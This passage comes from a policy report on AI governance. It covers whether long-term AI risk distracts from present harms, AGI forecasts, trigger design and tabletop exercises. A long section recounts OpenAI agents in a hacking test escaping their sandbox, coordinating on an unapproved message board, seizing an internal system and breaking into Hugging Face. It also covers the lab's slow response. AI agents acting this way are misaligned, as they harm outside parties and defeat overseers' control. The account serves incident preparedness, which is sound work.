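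If long-term risks were taking lawmakers' time from present harms, the bills they propose and pass should show it. American states are a useful test because they legislate on AI so often. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), 2.9% of the state AI bills counted were on frontier or foundation models and another 5.4% were on "AI safety". Larger shares were on high-risk AI and automated decisions (11.7%), employment (9.6%) and health (8.8%).

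The laws passed in 2026 focused even more on present harms. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen of them dealt with companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Those laws typically require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Only Illinois was then close to passing a new law on the safety of frontier models. It has since become the third state with such a law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

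In 2025, California and New York passed the first two state laws on frontier AI and the first two on companion chatbots. Two states are a small sample, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if planning for long-term risks took attention from present harms.

Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, an important protection, did lose ground in 2026. Brennen describes their "near total collapse", including that of Colorado's law, which legislators cut back to a much narrower version. Attention to long-term risk is unlikely to be the cause. The Trump administration had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considered burdensome, while signalling that it would leave child safety laws alone. Brennen thinks this pressure may have affected which laws states chose to pass. The administration also opposed state laws on frontier models, so supporters of both kinds of law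 faced the same opponent.

The groundwork for state legislation gives long-term risk even less room. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, and compared them with the research literature on AI risks:

| Risk | Share of research papers mentioning it | Share of committee reports mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
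| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| AI performing worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Counting mentions is a crude measure because a report can mention discrimination without proposing anything useful about it. Migineishvili and colleagues found the discussions of risk cursory, and many of the recommendations only called for more deliberation or another committee. In many sectors, the committees covered the benefits of AI in more depth than the risks, and in agriculture they mentioned no risks at all.

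Promised benefits also drew US senators' attention away from present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must stay ahead of China. Sam Altman of OpenAI talked about one day curing cancer, while acknowledging that current systems could not do it. Senators repeated such hopes without the qualifications. Leach argues that this made the harm AI was already doing, such as scams against older people, seem acceptable for the sake of future benefits.

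Leach was looking for industry influence, and another reader might have classified the same testimony differently. Still, the hearings suggest that critics who warn of distraction are partly right. Speculation about the future can draw attention from present harms, but in these hearings it was mostly about how good the future would be. Worry about superintelligence did not lead to much action either. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought "superhuman" AI might be only a couple of years away, but he still dismissed a pause in development as something that would not happen.

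Congress has since become more interested in long-term risks. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to research and score the public statements of every member. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously and 151 with no substantial statement on AI, though the author acknowledges that the scores are noisy. By September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported proposals from both parties amid concern that developers were losing control of frontier models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

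So far this interest has not taken attention from present concerns. The letter in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) raised concerns about both dangerous models and the loss of millions of jobs, and complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI.

The risk is greater if Congress does act. Brennen warns that a federal law on frontier models could severely disrupt what states have done, especially if it overrides state laws or bars new ones. Such a law could add rules on loss of control while removing some state protections against dynamic pricing or automated insurance decisions. People who care about present harms should therefore read the clause on state law first in any frontier bill.

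European specialists are divided about priorities. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and others over two rounds in mid-2024. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term risks than about existential risk. In the first round, 55% of respondents chose concentration of power as a threat to democratic societies, 46% chose disinformation and 41% chose algorithmic discrimination. Respondents disagreed over whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier systems. One called talk of safety "partly reductive" but thought it might be what made cooperation possible.

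The same panel ranked transparency and fairness first among the priorities for governing AI, and evaluating the safety of advanced models second. Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part, and very few came from industry, so the percentages mean little beyond the panel. But the ranking shows that informed people can give both kinds of work high priority.

### Whether talk of extinction is the cause

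A legislature's neglect of a present harm does not prove that talk of extinction caused it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally to test this causal claim. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws about future AI. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

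They asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had soared, for example, but the popularity of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of existential risk does. AI executives had plenty of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Politicians were also still passing laws on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

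Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim was "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the superintelligence petition, so critics may want to check the reasoning, much of which is about the burden of proof. Showing that ChatGPT could explain the investment boom does not show that warnings about all-powerful AI contributed nothing. Their California example is also out of date because the state passed a frontier AI law the following year, though the chatbot law it passed that same year supports their broader point.

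They conceded that long-term planning could distract from present harms, though not by much. Companies could talk about distant systems to play down harm from current ones, and a law could exempt developers until their models reached some future capability. Technical priorities can conflict too. Removing biased and toxic material from training data helps reduce discrimination, but someone worried about an AI takeover might consider it ineffective against that risk.

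### Money and staff

Work on long-term AI risk has some very generous funders. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Thorstad reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for its work on existential risk from AI. By comparison, ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

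These sums cover different periods and purposes, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. They also don't show where the money would have gone otherwise, which matters most. Someone who gives millions to prevent extinction from AI might otherwise have funded pandemic research, in which case campaigners against biased software have lost nothing, even if the difference looks unfair to them.

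Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 check by Grunewald, one of the few attempts to look at the evidence directly. Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became a news story that spring. Organisations working on present harms were also still winning grants. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But the check covers only the first few months, and foundations often take a year or more to change direction. It is also impossible to tell from a few grants how much the same groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

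Funders can also pay to place people in government. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, but Loi and colleagues do not say which present harm the Senate would have addressed if the adviser had worked elsewhere.

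Long-term planning and work on present harms compete for staff time when an organisation has a fixed budget. If a hospital has two people who understand its AI systems, a week spent rehearsing a shutdown keeps them from checking whether the triage software works equally well for all patients. Regulators have the same difficulty, because an inspector assigned to frontier models is not available to inspect recruitment software. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the European Union's AI Act useful as technology changes, two thirds of respondents rated enough resources for enforcement "very important", more than for any other factor.

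Some of the work addresses both present harms and longer-term risks, which reduces the conflict. The hospital needs a list of its AI systems, a record of what goes wrong and someone with the authority to switch a system off, whether it is worried about biased triage or about agents that ignore instructions. It should do this shared work first. After that, it has to choose, and recording what each choice displaced is more honest than claiming that nothing was displaced.

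### Reasoning that puts extinction above everything

In setting out AlgorithmWatch's case, Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention, and that research on them could in theory help work to hold today's AI accountable, and vice versa. They object to a method of setting priorities that they associate with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Their argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest or greedy.

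The method is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability, which gives its expected value, and to choose the action with the highest total. Suppose one programme would certainly save a million lives, and another would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, the second programme saves 10 million lives on average, so it would rank higher even if the first were five times as effective. If someone found a way to save 20 million lives today, a more optimistic guess about the future population would put the second programme ahead again.

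On this view, the two camps can cooperate only until they compete for the same money. Someone who follows the calculation strictly can support work on present harms when it also reduces the risk of extinction, but cannot treat those harms as comparably important, because the calculation gives extinction far more weight. Loi and colleagues write that "one framework is designed to override the other".

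They have three further objections to the calculation:

- Its probabilities are personal judgements, usually gathered by polling experts about something that has never happened. Multiplying them by enormous numbers makes them look more scientific than they are.
- It has no proper place for rights. Many people believe that a government may not violate someone's dignity in exchange for a benefit elsewhere, however large.
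- It may favour dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but it has more steps and gets less attention.

The last objection is also a partial answer to the main one. If violating rights makes collapse more likely, expected-value reasoning would place enormous value on protecting them too. That reasoning favours whatever people believe would most reduce the chance of extinction, which need not be research on AI takeover. AlgorithmWatch could fairly reply that this still treats rights as a means to an end. A family that a tax authority wrongly accuses of fraud deserves protection even if the accusation has no effect on whether civilisation survives.

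Planning does not need this method, and Loi and colleagues come close to saying so. They agree that future people matter and that everyone should take steps to leave them a decent world, but they say the "moral mathematics" is not essential to this. Mosca's inequality does not mention future generations, and the company weighing up a safeguard counted only its own losses. An organisation can also keep some duties out of its calculations. For example, a bank must obey the law against discrimination in lending, however likely it thinks superintelligence is.

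AlgorithmWatch is therefore right about one way of justifying long-term planning, and its argument is a good reason to ask funders and officials how they compare risks. But the argument does not show that this way of comparing risks has often decided real budgets. Most of the evidence is that people with a longtermist outlook have money and influence, and they may still decide their spending in other ways.

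### Attempts to bring the two camps together

Researchers have been trying to end this dispute for years. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems were connected and each camp could learn from the other. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more practical approach, the "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea they borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such an agreement, people support the same measure for different reasons without trying to settle their underlying disagreement. For example, someone worried about biased software and someone worried about loss of control could both vote for a rule requiring companies to report AI incidents.

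Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended in 2023 that people separate two arguments they often have at once, one about how likely and severe a particular risk is and the other about politics, including who gains when a risk gets attention. A company may well benefit from talking about extinction, but that does not make extinction less likely. Sætra and Danaher feared that if the camps focused on present harms and long-term risks kept fighting, nobody would manage either kind of risk properly.

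The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has questioned whether present harms and existential risk are separate. Most discussion of existential risk concerns a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller harms build up and reinforce each other. Manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

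*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest version of the argument. A risk factor makes other disasters more likely or harder to handle, even if it destroys nothing itself. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods made people distrust public health advice, a pandemic could kill many more of them. The paper presents this as a first step and leaves others to estimate the likelihood of each route to disaster.

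Experts seem to think that a familiar harm can become catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the years 2025 to 2030. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 12.8% for false or misleading information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. AlgorithmWatch distrusts subjective probabilities like these, so the comparison between them matters more than the numbers. The experts considered dangerous capabilities the greater threat, but the gap is too small to justify dismissing false or misleading information.

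The accumulative account gives people who fear extinction a reason to work on disinformation or surveillance. It is less useful for choosing between the two, because almost any harm might contribute to a collapse and nobody has measured how much. It could also make present harms seem to matter only when they threaten civilisation. Stix and Maas' approach avoids this second problem because each side keeps its own reasons. But it works only for measures both sides want, and it does not help a regulator with one vacancy decide whether to hire a specialist in discrimination or in frontier models.

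### What is established

Nearly all the evidence on lawmakers and public opinion comes from the United States, with some from Europe, so the answers may differ elsewhere.

| Where distraction might occur | What the evidence supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Reading about extinction does not consistently reduce concern about present harms. | The effect of years of coverage |
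| Lawmakers' time | American states have passed far more laws on present harms than on frontier models, and the loss of discrimination protections has likelier causes. | What Congress passes, and whether it overrides state laws |
| Money and staff | Long-term work has attracted very large sums, but there is no good evidence that they came from present-harm work. Within a fixed budget, the two do compete. | Records of funders or regulators moving money or people from one to the other |
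| Methods of reasoning | Expected-value sums that count all future generations can override any present harm. Planning does not require them. | How often such sums decide real budgets |

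## Setting triggers and rehearsing the response

An organisation that has set aside staff time for long-term risks has to tell those staff what to prepare for and by when. It can plan around triggers instead of forecasts of AGI, which differ by years, partly because the forecasters mean different things by AGI. A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that obliges the organisation to take a stated step. Staff need to know how they will find out that the event has happened and what they will do then, but they don't need to know when it will happen.

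### Current forecasts

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

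Hassabis's estimate of when human-level AI could arrive has moved quickly, from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May 2026 and 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason not to treat his dates as pure prediction.

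Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of it by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

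The two founders disagree more than their dates suggest. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expected full AGI, which could develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His timetable puts full AGI, which is much closer to what Hassabis means by AGI, in the early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by the middle of the year the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed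 slowdown would push them back.

Sceptics expect AGI to take longer. Marcus wrote in June that it would not come this decade (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). He used the strict definition Hassabis gave in January, which requires a system to be able to invent a theory of physics or a new kind of art, not just solve a conjecture. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

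Even a forecast with a clear definition can be fragile. The AI Futures Project published a simple model based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI makes them 2 times as fast, that the gain (the amount above 1) doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder arrives when they are 20 times as fast. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from mid-2026, Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

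In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4, and starting from that figure the wait is 13 months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo thinks is roughly the lowest believable figure, the wait is 44 months. The difference of more than two and a half years comes from disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers today.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Grey and Segerie report that in 2021 forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far above what they had thought plausible.

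The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a later tournament that covered three tests of language models. Specialists had assigned probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that occurred, while superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other kinds of events, had assigned them 7% to 20%.

It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. Grey and Segerie say experts did worse than forecasters, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one group of superforecasters missed by the widest margin in a 2021–2023 experiment.

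More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The group estimates that progress has gone at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, a year after the panel's results came out, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This one early result does not show that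 the panel's forecasts are too slow in general.

Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI until it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends scoring forecasters on milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. Planners can favour near-term questions too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, Common Dreams reported. He gave no probability, but he named a harm and a period, so a security team can at least ask what it would want ready by then.

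### Writing a trigger

"We will review our use of AI agents if the risk of loss of control increases" is not a trigger, because nobody could tell when it applied or who had to do anything. A usable trigger has six parts. A hospital whose AI agents order supplies and book operations might write this one:

| Part | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Indicator | AI agents acting outside their permissions |
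| Threshold | One confirmed case, at any organisation, involving the model the hospital uses |
| Source | The supplier's incident notices and the national cybersecurity agency's alerts |
| Owner | The duty IT manager, or a named deputy |
| Required step | Stop the agents placing orders or changing bookings, and have staff take over |
| Deadline | Four hours after the notice, even if the investigation is unfinished |

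Frontier developers' safety frameworks similarly link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. For most other organisations, capability is a poor trigger, and "AGI" is an especially poor one. Under Legg's proposed test for AGI, teams of people would spend months searching the system for weaknesses. A hospital that waited for the result might already have been using the system in its pharmacy during those months.

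The threshold also has to suit how often somebody checks it. Grey and Segerie describe a test of research-level mathematics on which the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. An annual review could miss every threshold set between those two scores.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale, that test procedures changed, and that many repeated observations depended on a few sources. A trigger based on a benchmark score should therefore specify the version, the test procedure, and what happens if the publisher stops producing the benchmark.

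### How much an alarm should change

An alarm does not always justify an expensive precaution. Suppose a company could pay £2m for a precaution that would avert a £20m loss. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%, because 10% of £20m is £2m. The company puts the chance at 5% this year, so it does not buy the precaution.

It also has an indicator that gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where the loss is coming and in 10% of the cases where it is not. To see what an alarm means, imagine 1,000 companies in the same position:

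| | Chance of loss before the alarm: 5% | Chance of loss before the alarm: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies facing the loss | 50 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 40 ÷ 135, about 30% | 8 ÷ 107, about 7% |
| Average loss averted by acting | £5.9m | £1.5m |
| Buy the £2m precaution? | Yes | No |

The same alarm leads to opposite decisions at different starting probabilities, because when a danger is rare, most alarms are false. For AI risks, the starting probability is the figure people trust least, but the company does not need to know it precisely. With this indicator, an alarm justifies the precaution whenever the starting probability is above about 1.4%, so a manager who believes it is 2% and another who believes it is 10% can agree on the trigger.

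A company that starts from 1% could look for an indicator with fewer false alarms. Halving the rate from 10% to 5% would raise the probability after an alarm to about 14%, enough to act. Alternatively, the company could add a second indicator as good as the original. If both gave an alarm, the probability would rise to about 39%, but only if the two were independent, and two dashboards that draw on the same benchmark are nearly the same indicator.

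The company could also choose a cheaper step. At about 7%, any step that averts the whole loss for less than £1.5m is still worth taking. This is a good reason to set triggers in stages. The first alarm prompts a cheap, reversible step, such as withdrawing the agents' access to payments, and the company takes the costly measure only after somebody has confirmed the problem.

Even in the 5% case, 70% of the alarms are false. People who have answered several may start to ignore them, or quietly raise the threshold during the next one. It is safer to log every false alarm and revise the trigger at a scheduled review. After a few months without a real incident, the log will also show roughly how often the indicator goes off for no reason. The 80% figure is much harder to check because there have been few real cases of AI agents escaping their operators' control.

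### Running a tabletop exercise

A sensible-looking trigger can still fail because the person responsible for it is on holiday or lacks the authority to act. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through a fictional one step by step while a facilitator gives them updates.

The hospital could test its trigger in a morning. The organiser picks what to test, in this case whether the duty manager can stop the agents within four hours, and writes a scenario that forces the manager to decide. At 9.00 the supplier emails to say that agents running on the same model have placed unauthorised orders at another hospital. At 9.20 the pharmacy finds a duplicate order, which might be an ordinary mistake. At 9.40 the supplier stops answering the phone. At 10.00 a surgeon objects that stopping the agents will delay 30 operations.

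At each point the participants have to state what they would do, on whose authority and with what information. They should look up the real telephone numbers and open the real contract. An observer records when they reach each decision and what delays them.

The review afterwards matters most. Suppose the observer noted that the group agreed to stop the agents at 9.50 but then discovered that only a contractor could withdraw the agents' permissions. The hospital should give the duty manager that power, name the person who will arrange it and set a date. It should then test the new control by switching the agents off for an hour on a quiet day, because discussing the control does not show that it works. A second exercise, with different staff and a different scenario, would show whether the plan works for people who did not write it.

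### What governments' exercises have found

Governments also use scenarios to explore dangers nobody has yet faced. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day. They included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the participants read a background paper beforehand, then worked through possible futures in small groups under a rule that let them repeat what others said but not reveal who said it.

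The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the front. They settled on five versions of 2030:

| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI barely improves and becomes easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI and mostly under its users' control | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
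| Two or more controllable superintelligences | AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to prevent their development |

The main conclusion was that governments should start preparing for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it is reasonable to doubt that such systems will come so soon, but unwise to be unprepared for them.

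The exercise was better at identifying dangers than at producing a plan. Three of the five responses depend on international cooperation, which no Canadian department can arrange alone, and none has an owner or a deadline. But some of the more detailed recommendations could become triggers. Participants suggested finding areas, such as critical infrastructure, where governments might need to limit AI, perhaps according to the percentage of tasks it has taken over. A ministry could choose a threshold, assign someone to measure the percentage every quarter, and decide now what happens when an electricity company exceeds the threshold.

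Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, report in *Planning and Preparedness* that a common finding across their work on AGI is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. But they also ask what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. An emergency plan that relies on shutdown is therefore most useful for AI that people can still switch off.

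Neither RAND's finding nor the Ottawa workshop shows that people who rehearse respond better later. Testing that would require comparing how prepared and unprepared organisations handled similar emergencies, and serious incidents involving AI agents are still too few and too varied for a fair comparison. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is only one case, but companies have published enough about it to show where their preparations worked and where they failed.

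### The Hugging Face incident as a test of readiness

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they broke into Hugging Face because it might hold the solutions. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) took the figure of 700 from an independent investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI.

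OpenAI published a detailed chronology in August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool gives an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
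| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

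Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using AI to sort real warnings from routine ones, and made it public five days after it began. OpenAI took eight days to get its alert, nine to make the connection and ten to disclose it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate about the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had made its announcement three days earlier.

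Fuller disclosure took longer. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's full account did not appear until 26 August. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister raised it publicly on 24 September, 14 weeks later. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. A hospital whose trigger relies on public announcements could respond months late, so it should ask its supplier for direct notice.

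OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, although the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. But OpenAI also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced it to the test, but no rule required them to stop. Pausing a test is a minor disruption compared with a break-in at another company, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause.

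The warnings also reached different people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI at first treated the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of misalignment. Its response to the 5 July incident was therefore to fix the software flaw, and the agents found another way out about a day after the tests resumed.

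Practice alone may not help. OpenAI in effect had a live rehearsal on 5 July, with the same agents and the same kind of test, but it learned too narrow a lesson.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to a model with published weights, run on their own machines, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. An exercise using realistic attack records would probably have exposed the problem before the attack.

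### Emergency plans after the incident

OpenAI has since written something close to a proper trigger. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

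Other parts were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August. The company was still developing a severity scale that would set out the required response to particular behaviour, such as agents coordinating without permission. It was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Its emergency plan will specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

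Approval to restart a test deserves as much attention as the power to stop it, given what happened after 7 July. A sensible plan would require someone outside the team running the test to agree that the team understands why the agents misbehaved, as well as how they got out.

Stopping the models also took OpenAI more than a week. It began ending the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. Any organisation that might have to stop an AI system quickly needs an up-to-date list of every running copy, what each can reach and which passwords or access keys it holds.

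By September OpenAI was stopping sooner. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. It had found no evidence of a compromise, but Ortutay reports that it paused training of its most advanced models the next day. Two days after that, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns. The new procedures may have helped, but the company was also under intense public scrutiny, so its behaviour that month is weak evidence of how it would respond to an alert that nobody outside knew about.

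## What a firm that only uses AI should plan and pay for

A bank, hospital group or manufacturer can limit how much it would lose if the AI it uses misbehaved or suddenly became unavailable, though it cannot prevent superintelligence. Its board usually sets the budget for limiting these losses when it reviews the risk register, the list of things that could seriously harm the organisation.

### The risk register

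How high AI ranks in the risk register depends on how far ahead the board looks. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for severity over two years and 5th over ten years, above inequality and pollution. A board that discusses only the ten worst risks over the next two years would therefore not get to AI.

The World Economic Forum suggests that the two-year ranking may be low because respondents think the harms are still distant, or because they count them under other risks, such as misinformation, which ranked second over the same period. When respondents chose the top risk for 2026, AI came eighth, though only 4% picked it. The results came out in January, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

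Entries in the risk register are more useful if they describe events at the firm itself, such as "our ordering agents exceed their permissions" or "our main AI supplier is unavailable for three weeks", because nobody can act on an entry headed "superintelligence". Each entry needs an owner and an estimate of how long the firm would take to prepare. Under Mosca's rule, the firm may have to start a slow measure long before the risk enters a two-year forecast.

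The share of S&P 500 companies telling investors that AI is a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The Conference Board, the business research group that counted the disclosures, found that companies worried mainly about reputation, security and compliance. Dependence on suppliers gets less attention. Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* found that about one in ten companies had added or expanded a warning about outside AI providers in the past year.

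A company can disclose a risk without having acted on it. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) looked for signs of action at 3,048 American companies. Only 8% disclosed that the board oversaw AI, 9% disclosed an AI policy, and 16% had at least one director with AI skills. Some companies may do these things without disclosing them, so the true shares could be higher. Directors who can't tell from their company's papers who oversees AI should ask at the next meeting.

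### Which measures are worth it anyway

Most of what a deployer can do about loss of control also helps with ordinary failures, so it is no-regret, at least in its cheaper form:

| Measure | No-regret? |
|---|---|
| List of what AI agents may do unsupervised | Yes |
| Limits and a shut-off | Yes |
| Logs | Yes, for agents that can move money, change records or control equipment |
| Plan for losing an AI provider | A basic plan is. A second provider on permanent standby makes sense mainly for critical services |
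| Contract exit terms | Yes, when signing or renewing. Breaking a contract to get them may not be |
| Staff able to work without the system | Yes, for work that cannot stop |
| Insurance | Reading the exclusions is. Extra cover depends on its price |

### What agents may do, and how to stop them

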